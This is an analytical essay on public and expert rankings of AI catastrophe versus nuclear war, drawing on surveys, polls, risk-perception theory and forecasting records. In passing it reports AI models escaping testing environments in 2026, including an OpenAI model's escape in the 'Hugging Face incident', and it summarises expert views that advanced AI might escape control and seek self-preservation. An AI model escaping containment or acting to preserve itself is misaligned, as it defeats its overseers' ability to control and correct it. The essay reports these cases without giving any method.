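Personal control is people's ability to protect themselves from a danger. They can wear a seat belt in a car, but they can do almost nothing about an incoming missile or an AI system that has escaped its makers. Lack of control contributes to dread risk, so it should make people worry more about these dangers. It also gives them little reason to spend their own time on the problem. They may still support public spending on it, because only a government can deal with a danger that nobody can avoid alone.

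A few heads of state could start or prevent a nuclear war, and a few companies build the most advanced AI systems. Someone who distrusts these leaders and companies will worry more because they are in charge. But she might not want to spend taxpayers' money on AI safety, because she thinks the companies should pay to make their own products safe.

Someone who believes a disaster cannot be prevented has no reason to pay for prevention, even if they have good reason to fear it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man puts the chance of extinction this century at 10% from AI and 1% from nuclear war. He thinks an extra billion dollars would cut the nuclear risk by a tenth, or 0.1 percentage points, and leave the AI risk unchanged. He should spend all of it on preventing nuclear war, even though he thinks AI is ten times as likely to cause extinction.

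### A survey of 100 risks

The best evidence on how Americans set such priorities comes from *Priorities for Preventive Action*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman. During Donald Trump's first term, he surveyed 3,000 American adults online about 100 life-threatening risks. These included all 69 that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, along with risks that could plausibly kill many people in future, such as nuclear war and artificial intelligence.

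Respondents saw two randomly chosen risks at a time and picked the one that ranked higher on one of nine questions. Each person made 15 comparisons in each of four rounds. Friedman scored each risk by the share of its pairings that it won, basing each score on about 400 comparisons. Respondents had to choose between the two risks, but the scores are only relative. A risk could win most of its pairings on spending even if people wanted to spend very little on any of the 100 risks.

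Respondents had a good idea of which risks kill more people. The correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82, and the average respondent got 72% of the comparisons right. But this knowledge had little to do with how they wanted to spend money. Friedman used a regression to estimate how strongly each judgement predicted spending priorities, holding the others constant. The coefficient was 0.41 for how unfair a risk is to its victims, 0.34 for how much responsibility the government has for reducing it, and only 0.11 for how much harm it did last year. A risk that won 10 percentage points more of its pairings on unfairness tended to win about 4 points more on spending.

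For example, respondents ranked terrorism 51st for deaths, about level with tornadoes and bicycle accidents, but third for spending. They also ranked it second for unfairness and for government responsibility. Results were similar among Republicans and Democrats, and among people with and without a college degree.

Control affects the two judgements that mattered most, which were unfairness and government responsibility. In a follow-up survey of 500 people, respondents tended to justify their answers about unfairness by citing how much control victims had over their exposure, whether someone had inflicted the harm deliberately, and how much pain it caused. They tended to hold the government responsible when a risk affected many citizens who couldn't combat it without public help. This suggests that people usually give a risk higher priority in public spending when they lack personal control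 over it, as long as they think the government can do something about it.

### Where nuclear war and AI came

Friedman's appendix gives results for both. In the table, the percentage is the share of pairings that each won.

| Question about each pair of risks | Nuclear war | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Which should the US government spend more money in total to reduce? | 21st (66%) | 88th (26%) |
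| Which should get an extra $1 billion? | 27th (62%) | 86th (30%) |
| Which harmed Americans more last year? | 96th (15%) | 95th (17%) |
| Which killed more Americans last year? | 98th (11%) | 96th (13%) |
| Which is more unfair to the people it harms? | 11th (70%) | 93rd (26%) |
| Which does the government have more responsibility for reducing? | 1st (86%) | 69th (39%) |
| Which could do more harm in a particularly disastrous year? | 5th (72%) | 97th (25%) |
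| Which is more likely to get worse? | 31st (61%) | 75th (38%) |
| Which worries you more? | 7th (73%) | 90th (30%) |

When respondents compared pairs of risks on spending, nuclear war won 40 percentage points more of its pairings than AI did. Last year's harm can't explain this gap, because respondents ranked both near the bottom for it. Based on Friedman's coefficients, unfairness accounts for about 18 of the 40 points (0.41 × 44), government responsibility for 16 (0.34 × 47), and the belief that nuclear war was more likely to get worse for another 4. These add up to nearly the whole gap without counting disaster potential or worry, neither of which was a statistically significant predictor.

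Nuclear war came first for responsibility and seventh for worry, but only 21st for spending. It trailed terrorism by 14 points on spending. Respondents thought terrorism more unfair to its victims, more likely to get worse and more harmful in the past year, and the coefficients for those three differences predict a gap of about 13 points. This is a simpler explanation than a belief that money would do no good. Also, as Friedman points out, a voter can consistently believe that nuclear defence is the government's job and that the arsenal costs too much.

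The survey can't rule out, though, that people gave a risk low priority because they thought nothing could feasibly be done about it. Friedman accepts that this may happen, but he didn't ask about it separately. He argues that asking which spending is most cost-effective would be almost the same as asking which spending people want. The two questions are worth separating, as the invented example shows. The man in it gives AI low priority only because he believes money won't help, and new evidence about safety research might change his ranking.

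The coefficients also don't show what causes what. Someone who already wants more spending on nuclear war might say that the government is responsible for it because that justifies the spending. Friedman has a good reply to the same worry about perceived harm. If people had adjusted their beliefs about harm to fit their spending preferences, those beliefs would have been less accurate and would have predicted spending preferences better. He can't check answers about unfairness or responsibility this way because there are no official statistics on either, and he acknowledges that voters may use such claims to defend policies they support for other reasons.

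### Why last year's deaths are a poor test

Nuclear war killed no Americans in the year before the survey, so respondents were right to rank it near the bottom for deaths. They could still have wanted to spend a great deal on preventing it. If a nuclear war had a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would kill 100 million Americans, the average toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, more than twice the 45,000 that Friedman gives for suicide. Yet the official count would be zero in 999 years out of 1,000. Deaths from human extinction would never appear in an official count, because no one would be left to read it.

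The small coefficient for harm therefore shows that people don't set priorities by last year's damage, which is sensible for this kind of risk, but it doesn't show that they ignore the size of a possible nuclear war. The correlation of 0.82 has a similar limit. It shows that Americans know roughly how often people die of cancer or in car accidents, but it doesn't show whether they can judge the chance of something that has never happened.

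Friedman anticipates part of this objection. He notes that cancer kills about as many Americans each year as all the US soldiers who have ever died in foreign wars, and that only the most disastrous conflicts exceed that toll. But a large nuclear exchange would be one of those conflicts, and most of its victims would be civilians.

He also asked which risk could do more harm in a particularly disastrous year, which should have captured the worst cases. But heart disease, contaminated drinking water, cancer and drunk driving all ranked above nuclear war, although a full nuclear exchange could kill more people than drunk driving could in any year. This suggests that many respondents read the question differently. They may have pictured a bad but believable year, so that their answers also reflected how likely they thought each harm was. If so, the survey does not cleanly measure how severe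 people thought a nuclear war would be.

AI's position is even harder to interpret, because respondents probably weren't thinking of a catastrophe. They saw the words "artificial intelligence" several years before ChatGPT, and ranked AI between benign tumours and nanotechnology for spending and below bicycle accidents for disaster potential. They also considered it one of the least unfair risks on the list, which would be strange if they had imagined it killing people who had no say in building the system. The survey is good evidence that Americans gave AI very little priority at the time, but weak evidence of how they would rank an AI catastrophe against nuclear war today.

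### Many people now expect extinction but few vote on it

At the time of Friedman's survey, AI ranked low for both worry and spending. By 2026 a gap had opened between the two. In The Argument's poll, which ran from 29 May to 3 June, 27% of registered voters thought extinction by AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction by AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

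These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought AI was likely to end humanity and named it as a top issue. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes the comparison imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly more likely to treat AI as a voting issue. About two-thirds of the voters who named AI didn't think extinction was likely, and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

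### Competition from other issues

Part of the gap exists because voters could name only two issues and AI had strong competition. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters at the November midterms called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote.

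AI doesn't always rank so low. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI mattered more to voters as an election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. But the firm's presentation, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), ties this concern to the cost of living and reports that 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for AI displacing whole industries. AI can evidently become an important political issue without voters giving any more weight to extinction.

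Competition from other issues should lower AI's score among all voters, but there should still be a clear difference between those who expect extinction and those who don't. The difference in The Argument's poll was very small, which timing may partly explain. A voter who thinks AI will probably end humanity 200 years from now can reasonably give priority to this month's grocery bill.

Some critics of extinction warnings fear that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks,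 its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rating rose by 0.31 points, but this rise was no longer significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

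The headlines had inconsistent effects on concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read the existential headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, found no drop. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. Even people who had just read about catastrophe considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

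This is reassuring about concern, but setting priorities requires trade-offs. A person can rate both kinds of harm higher after reading a headline, but a legislature that spends another million dollars on preventing extinction has a million less for everything else. The main results cover what AI could do, how likely each harm is and how much impact it would have, but not how people would divide a budget.

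### Do people hold back because AI is useful?

AI's benefits might make people reluctant to act against it even if they fear it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) gives some support to this idea, since 57% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years. But medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which more people expected a positive effect than a negative one. 18% expected a positive effect on the country as a whole, while 39% expected a negative one.

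Perceived benefits seem to influence which measures people prefer more than whether they want any. *AI Toplines* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gave respondents a choice between safety requirements for advanced systems and a temporary ban on anything more powerful than existing ones. They preferred the requirements by 66% to 21%, but they preferred the ban to no regulation of AI systems by 63% to 17%. Most voters apparently want to keep AI but would give up further progress if the alternative were no rules.

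### Do people think nothing can be done?

Most voters want the government to prevent an AI catastrophe, which few would ask for if they thought one was unavoidable. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 62% wanted the government to lead on safety standards, and 24% preferred to leave this to companies. In the same poll, 84% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, but the statement they were given began with a claim that the risk was serious. Many people will agree with almost anything worded that way, so the choice between government and companies is better evidence.

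These answers suggest that most people think governments could control AI and aren't doing so. That belief could make people both worry and demand regulation. It is less clear whether people think spending or regulation would prevent extinction, since the questions covered AI's risks in general. Someone might support tests for cyberattacks and bioweapons while believing nobody could contain a superintelligent system.

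Voters may also feel that they have no way to act on their concern. In a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. A voter who sees no party offering the policy she wants has little reason to call AI a voting issue, however worried she is. This lack of personal political control could lower AI's score in an election poll without lowering the share of public money she thinks should go to reducing AI risk.

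### How firmly do people believe it?

People can tell a pollster that extinction is likely without having thought about it before or acting on it afterwards. This would explain why voters in The Argument's poll who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to name AI as a top issue. It also fits how much answers about extinction change with the wording of the question.

Annenberg's data give an indirect check, because 1,241 people answered both its spring and summer surveys. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the gap may be because people changed their minds over the four months. But the correlation for how often people said they used AI was only 0.66, so their opinions about its effects were almost as stable as their reports of how often they used it. General attitudes to AI therefore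 don't seem to be arbitrary answers. Beliefs about extinction, which Annenberg didn't ask about, could be much less stable.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think people can hold such a belief sincerely while it remains theoretical, because they don't see AI causing harm in their own lives. Jain compares this to public opinion on abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

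Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make a similar argument from the perspective of campaigners. They tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience.

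Nuclear war doesn't fit the first explanation, fear of death, very well, since campaigners against nuclear weapons mobilised large numbers of people by talking about mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that in the 1950s and 1960s many people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, and that images of Hiroshima and Nagasaki kept the danger concrete for those who didn't. If they are right, the lack of a comparable experience is a bigger obstacle to making AI catastrophe a priority than fear of death is.

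The escapes from testing environments and the public warnings in the summer and autumn of 2026 gave Americans something more concrete to think about. But EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that respondents to an AP-NORC survey published before the November elections ranked the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

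## How much of the ranking is group identity?

People learn much of what they fear from the groups they belong to, whether a party, a church or a profession. But in 2025 both Democrats and Republicans ranked nuclear war above AI by wide margins, so group identity explains little of that ranking among Americans. It probably explains more of the recent rise in liberals' worry about AI. It may also explain some of the disagreement between effective altruists and nuclear specialists, although differences in what the two groups know and whom they recruit could produce the same pattern.

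### Cultural theory and cultural cognition

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that disputes about danger are partly disputes about how society should work. Their cultural theory of risk sorts ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on each other. "Grid" is how much rank, age, sex or office determines what a person may do.

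Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, describe the four worldviews that result. Hierarchists, who are high on both dimensions, tend to trust officials and experts and worry most about threats to social order, such as crime. Egalitarians, who are high on group and low on grid, suspect powerful and secretive institutions. They fear the dangers those institutions create, and irreversible global catastrophes. Individualists, who are low on both, worry most about limits on their freedom to bargain and trade. Fatalists live under rules that other people made and see themselves as outsiders.

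In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan identifies two claims in the theory. The first is that beliefs about danger help to hold a way of life together, because people who think that breaking a norm puts everyone at risk have a reason to blame and restrain whoever breaks it. The second is that people tend to adopt beliefs that support their own way of life. An individualist is inclined to doubt that industry is poisoning rivers, because accepting this would mean accepting restrictions on industry. An egalitarian who already thinks big business is unjust finds the same claim easy to believe.

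Kahan's own approach, cultural cognition, adds a psychological explanation. In one version, people credit or dismiss dangers in whatever way protects their standing in a group. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007) uses this idea to explain why white men fear various risks less than women and minorities do. Judging risks this way can make sense for the individual. Her opinion about nuclear winter has almost no effect on whether one happens, but she could lose her friends if she disagrees with all of them about it.

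These ideas don't yield an obvious ranking of AI and nuclear war. An egalitarian can blame AI on large companies and nuclear weapons on generals, and so consider both very dangerous. An individualist has a motive to dismiss warnings about AI, because they lead to calls for regulation, but no similar motive to dismiss warnings about nuclear war. If that is right, individualists should rate nuclear war further above AI than egalitarians do.

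### How much do worldviews explain?

Researchers measure worldviews by asking people whether they agree with statements about government, equality and authority. The first widely used questionnaire, by Karl Dake, had a separate scale for each worldview. Kahan objects that a person can then score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, and the theory makes no definite prediction about what that person will fear. He instead uses two continuous scales, which together place each person at a single point.

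*Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris, 1998) reports a survey of 1,022 French adults, who responded to 20 of Dake's statements and answered questions about 20 risks. The four cultural scales based on those statements explained at most 6% of the differences in how people perceived any of the risks. Marris and colleagues found up to 14% among 201 people in Norfolk, England, whereas psychometric qualities such as control and catastrophic potential explained as much as 50% in some cases. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* puts the usual figures lower, at about 5% for cultural theory and 20% for the psychometric approach.

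Such percentages are easier to interpret as the chance of correctly guessing, from the questionnaires of two people picked at random, which of them considers a hazard riskier. If the scores follow a bell curve, that chance is ½ + arcsin(*R*)/π, where *R* is the square root of the share of variation explained. This gives 58% for the French result, 62% for the Norfolk one and 75% for the best psychometric result, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

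The French figure is probably too low. People often gave inconsistent answers to statements meant to measure the same worldview, and this noise hides part of any real relationship. The scales' reliability, which measures this consistency, ranged from 0.44 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect. Dividing 6% by those values gives a rough corrected range of 10–14%. Brenot and colleagues point out that the questionnaire could fail even if the theory is right. The comparison with psychometric qualities is also a little unfair to cultural theory, because someone who calls a hazard deadly and uncontrollable has nearly called it risky already, while her opinion on racial discrimination is about a different subject.

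Even a corrected figure of 14% would leave most of the variation unexplained, and it applies to only one hazard at a time. A worldview that made people more afraid of both AI and nuclear war could predict each fear without predicting which hazard they rank higher.

On present evidence, national culture doesn't explain much of the ranking either. Nuclear war ranked above AI in all nine Western countries that YouGov polled in 2025. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) expected Chinese people to give lower probabilities of extinction than Americans, partly because collectivist societies may worry less about technology. The median estimate for this century was 15% in China and 5% in the US, but with only 143 Chinese and 185 American respondents, the difference wasn't statistically significant. They didn't ask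 for separate estimates for AI and nuclear war.

### Democrats, Republicans and AI

In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 56% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans chose nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction. For AI, the figures were 12% and 18%. Nuclear war led by 44 points among Democrats and 37 among Republicans, so knowing someone's party would hardly have helped predict which of the two they ranked higher.

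The six-point party gap on AI may not be real. YouGov questioned 406 Democrats and 286 Republicans, and the margin of error on the difference between them, allowing for weighting, is about seven points. The limit of three picks could also have produced a gap, because 56% of Democrats chose climate change (against 12% of Republicans) and 35% chose a pandemic (against 19%). In 2025, concern about climate change was a mark of party membership in a way that concern about nuclear war or AI was not.

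Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021, but that the parties were level by June 2025. *What's scaring people about AI?* by Travis M., an online study of 403 Americans in October 2025, found no link between politics and overall concern about AI. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, and all the demographic and political variables together explained only 8% of the differences between people.

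Within a year the left had become clearly more worried. By early 2026, YouGov found Democrats more concerned than Republicans that a technology would end the human race. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported an even wider gap in the share who called AI's risks very serious. The best evidence of change is YouGov's repeated question about AI ending humanity. Liberals were slightly less concerned than conservatives in 2023 but far more concerned in September 2026.

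| Date | What the figure counts | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| August 2025 | Chose AI among the likeliest causes of extinction | 12% | 18% |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
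| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) |
| September 2026 | Say AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |

Deep values alone can't explain this, because few people's views on equality or authority changed that much in three years. Regular use of AI is a poor explanation too. According to YouGov (2026), very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI by March 2026 (71% vs. 61%), but less likely to use it regularly (18% vs. 28%).

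Cultural cognition offers a better explanation if AI's political associations have changed. The heads of several technology companies attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and his administration has since championed the AI industry and opposed state laws to regulate it. Liberals might have come to see AI as the project of people they distrust, and conservatives might have become more willing to defend it. This fits the timing, but none of these polls tests it. Liberals may simply have found the warnings of 2026 more convincing, for reasons unrelated to Trump.

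Liberals might now be about as worried about AI as about nuclear weapons. Their 61% is close to the 66% that YouGov recorded for nuclear weapons among all Americans in 2023. But the YouGov figure is three years old and isn't specific to liberals. More liberals might also still choose nuclear war than AI if they had to name the more likely cause.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

If people judge dangers by which side a warning comes from, the same warning should persuade one group but not another. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives some evidence of this. Engagious, a message-testing firm, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show their reaction.

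The first round's script relied on the warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei that convinced liberals more than conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced their warnings with an account of the OpenAI model's escape that summer, which it calls the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect and says the finished argument works with both liberals and conservatives.

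Conservatives' reaction to the first script looks like cultural cognition, but Musk, who spent heavily to get Trump elected in 2024, is an unlikely example of a messenger only liberals would trust. Conservatives may simply have wanted evidence, and the first script offered the opinions of three businessmen instead. The second script's success supports that reading, since a purely tribal audience would have found a way to dismiss the incident too. But the second script also differed in other ways, such as its open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores.

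Ideology had more influence on which policies people liked. Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules. Conservatives were more concerned about China getting advanced chips. In the first round, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. A campaigner could therefore win support for safety rules without changing how anyone ranks AI against nuclear war.

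Kahan and colleagues designed a cleaner test in 2010, using the dispute over vaccinating girls against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. They attributed arguments for and against vaccination to fictional experts who visibly held different cultural values. Readers divided more sharply along cultural lines when the experts took the sides readers expected, and less sharply when the experts swapped sides. A similar experiment on AI could have a retired general and an environmental campaigner make the same case, word for word, to randomly chosen readers.

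### Beliefs about the end of the world

Religion might affect the ranking because people who expect God to end the world have less reason to expect a technology to do it. In August 2025, 19% of Republicans chose "a religious apocalypse" as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 5% of Democrats. Among Republicans, 18% chose AI.

Religious believers may also find the end of the world less frightening, since some of those who expect God to bring it about presumably expect him to save them. In April 2023, YouGov found that 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned that it would. For nuclear weapons, the two shares were nearly equal.

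In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical, Jewish, Muslim and nonreligious Americans about these beliefs. Nearly a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. This is less at odds with the 5% median for extinction in Coleman and colleagues' survey than it seems. Billet explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people who expect "the end of the world" mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation.

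Billet and colleagues measured five aspects of these beliefs: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine force will, how much influence the person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to expect a divine cause. They also took a more positive view of the end than other groups. Nonreligious people felt it was further off.

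Each participant then read about one randomly chosen category of global risk (Petrova 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). People who thought the world would end soon or that humans would cause its end considered the risk more severe. Those who expected the end soon were also more willing to support extreme measures against the risk, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing. People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk but also supported extreme measures more, which the researchers admit is puzzling. The patterns held after the researchers adjusted for conservatism and religious fundamentalism, though the survey can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes.

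These results are more relevant to how much priority people give the two risks than to which one they rank higher. Nuclear war was an example in the geopolitical category and AI in the technological one, so no participant compared them. Someone who thinks the end is in God's hands has as little reason to spend money preventing a nuclear war as preventing an AI catastrophe. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* quotes Billet as saying that such differences make it hard for cultural groups to coordinate their responses to global risks. They would make coordination hard even if every group ranked the risks in the same order.

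### AI experts disagree along similar lines

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found something like two worldviews within one profession. Of the 1,090 people he contacted, 111 AI experts took part, most of them academics. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

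The two camps also differed in what they had read. Field asked about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew the concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 23% of the sample knew the concept that well, so the 15% amounts to about four people. The gap was smaller for "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Of those familiar with it, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, while 41% of the others did.

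Field asked people whether catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, but people who were already worried may have sought the research out. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also supported the study.

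Field also tested whether a short passage could change people's minds. He randomly assigned each participant either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so he could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes' reading would also be unlikely to overturn a professional's view of her own field. The XPT provides stronger evidence that arguments alone rarely settle the matter, because months of debate there didn't bring superforecasters and experts much closer together.

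### Effective altruists and nuclear specialists

Effective altruists usually put AI first. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of the movement, has for years placed AI at the top of its list of pressing world problems and nuclear war further down. Ord, whose estimates put AI far ahead of nuclear war, helped found the movement. But Rethink Priorities has repeatedly surveyed effective altruists and found that the most engaged members give AI a higher priority than the less engaged do. These are mostly rankings of priority, so they reflect how neglected a problem is as well as how likely a catastrophe is.

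Nuclear specialists more often treat AI as something that could make nuclear war more or less likely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's warnings and Scharre and Depp's more hopeful account both concern AI inside the nuclear chain of command. Veterans of the American atomic bomb project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945, but its Doomsday Clock, which represents how close humanity is to destroying itself, now takes account of climate change, biological threats and AI as well as nuclear weapons. In January 2026 the Bulletin set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, though that single setting doesn't show which danger the Bulletin considers greatest.

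Part of the difference between the two communities may therefore come from how they classify a nuclear war that AI helps to start. But specialists also seem to rate the risks they study higher than outsiders do, as the XPT's nuclear experts did for extinction from nuclear war.

### Four ways a group can come to agree

At least four things could explain why the most engaged effective altruists care most about AI. The same explanations apply to AI safety researchers and nuclear specialists and, with some changes, to political parties.

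People may join groups that already share their view and leave those that don't. Suppose 100 people join a local group and 40 of them rank AI above nuclear war. If half of the other 60 leave and nobody changes their mind, 40 of the remaining 70 members, or 57%, rank AI higher. To measure this effect, researchers would need to question people before they join and keep questioning those who leave, because a survey of current members can't detect it.

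Groups may also change what their members think. Some programmes have more applicants than places. If one chose among suitable applicants by lottery, researchers could compare the winners' views with the losers' a year later. They would have started out alike, so any difference should be due to the programme. But the lottery wouldn't show whether the difference came from friendship and trust or from what the winners learned.

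Specialists may rank the risks differently because they know more. If so, giving people on both sides the same good information should bring their estimates closer together. That doesn't always happen. In a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, Kahan and colleagues found little difference between cultural groups among people who had read nothing about the technology, but those who read a balanced account of its risks and benefits divided along cultural lines. A comparable test here would be to teach nuclear specialists about AI safety and AI researchers about nuclear strategy, then see whether their estimates of the two risks converged. If knowledge explains the rankings, the better-informed people in each field should also make better forecasts on questions that resolve within a few years.

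Finally, people can have a financial reason to agree with their group. A safety researcher's grants may depend on people taking AI risk seriously, while an engineer at an AI company may own shares that would lose value if governments restricted the technology. Nuclear analysts also need funders to take nuclear risk seriously. If people are saying things they don't believe, they should give different answers when they are anonymous or paid for accuracy. But incentives can also influence which arguments people read, leading them to sincerely believe what their colleagues believe. An anonymous survey would not reveal this. It would help to check whether people's estimates change after they change jobs, though many will have moved because their opinions had already changed.

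Recruitment may well explain effective altruists' ranking, since people often join the movement because they already want to work on large risks. It is unlikely to explain the 19-point rise among American liberals, because few people choose their politics over AI. Liberals were more likely persuaded by people and media they trust, or by the news itself. A survey that had followed the same liberals and conservatives since 2023 and recorded where they got their news could help distinguish these causes.

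## How far can the probability estimates be trusted?

Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 10 of them. If it rains on 30, her forecasts were too low. Useful forecasts also need resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who said 10% every morning would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, the measure of accuracy in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) and many other studies, rewards both calibration and resolution.

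Nobody can build up a record of forecasting human extinction, because it can happen at most once and would leave nobody to score the forecasts. In the XPT, the median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If that extinction doesn't happen, the experts will have given the actual outcome a probability of 97% and the superforecasters 99.62%. This would favour the superforecasters by 1.03 to 1, which is almost no evidence. If there were 100 independent risks of this kind, each with the same two estimates, a century without a disaster would favour the lower estimate by about 14 to 1, but there aren't that many such risks.

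Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues point out that many important risks have no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Researchers can instead test forecasters on short-run questions, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that good short-run proxies for extinction are hard to find.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

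By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-run questions had resolved, covering AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The table shows how little probability each group had given to what AI achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
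| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same rapid progress in language models lay behind all four results, so it would be fairer to say that forecasters made one large mistake about AI than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 3 in 100,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'.

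Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were more accurate only in AI. The median expert forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

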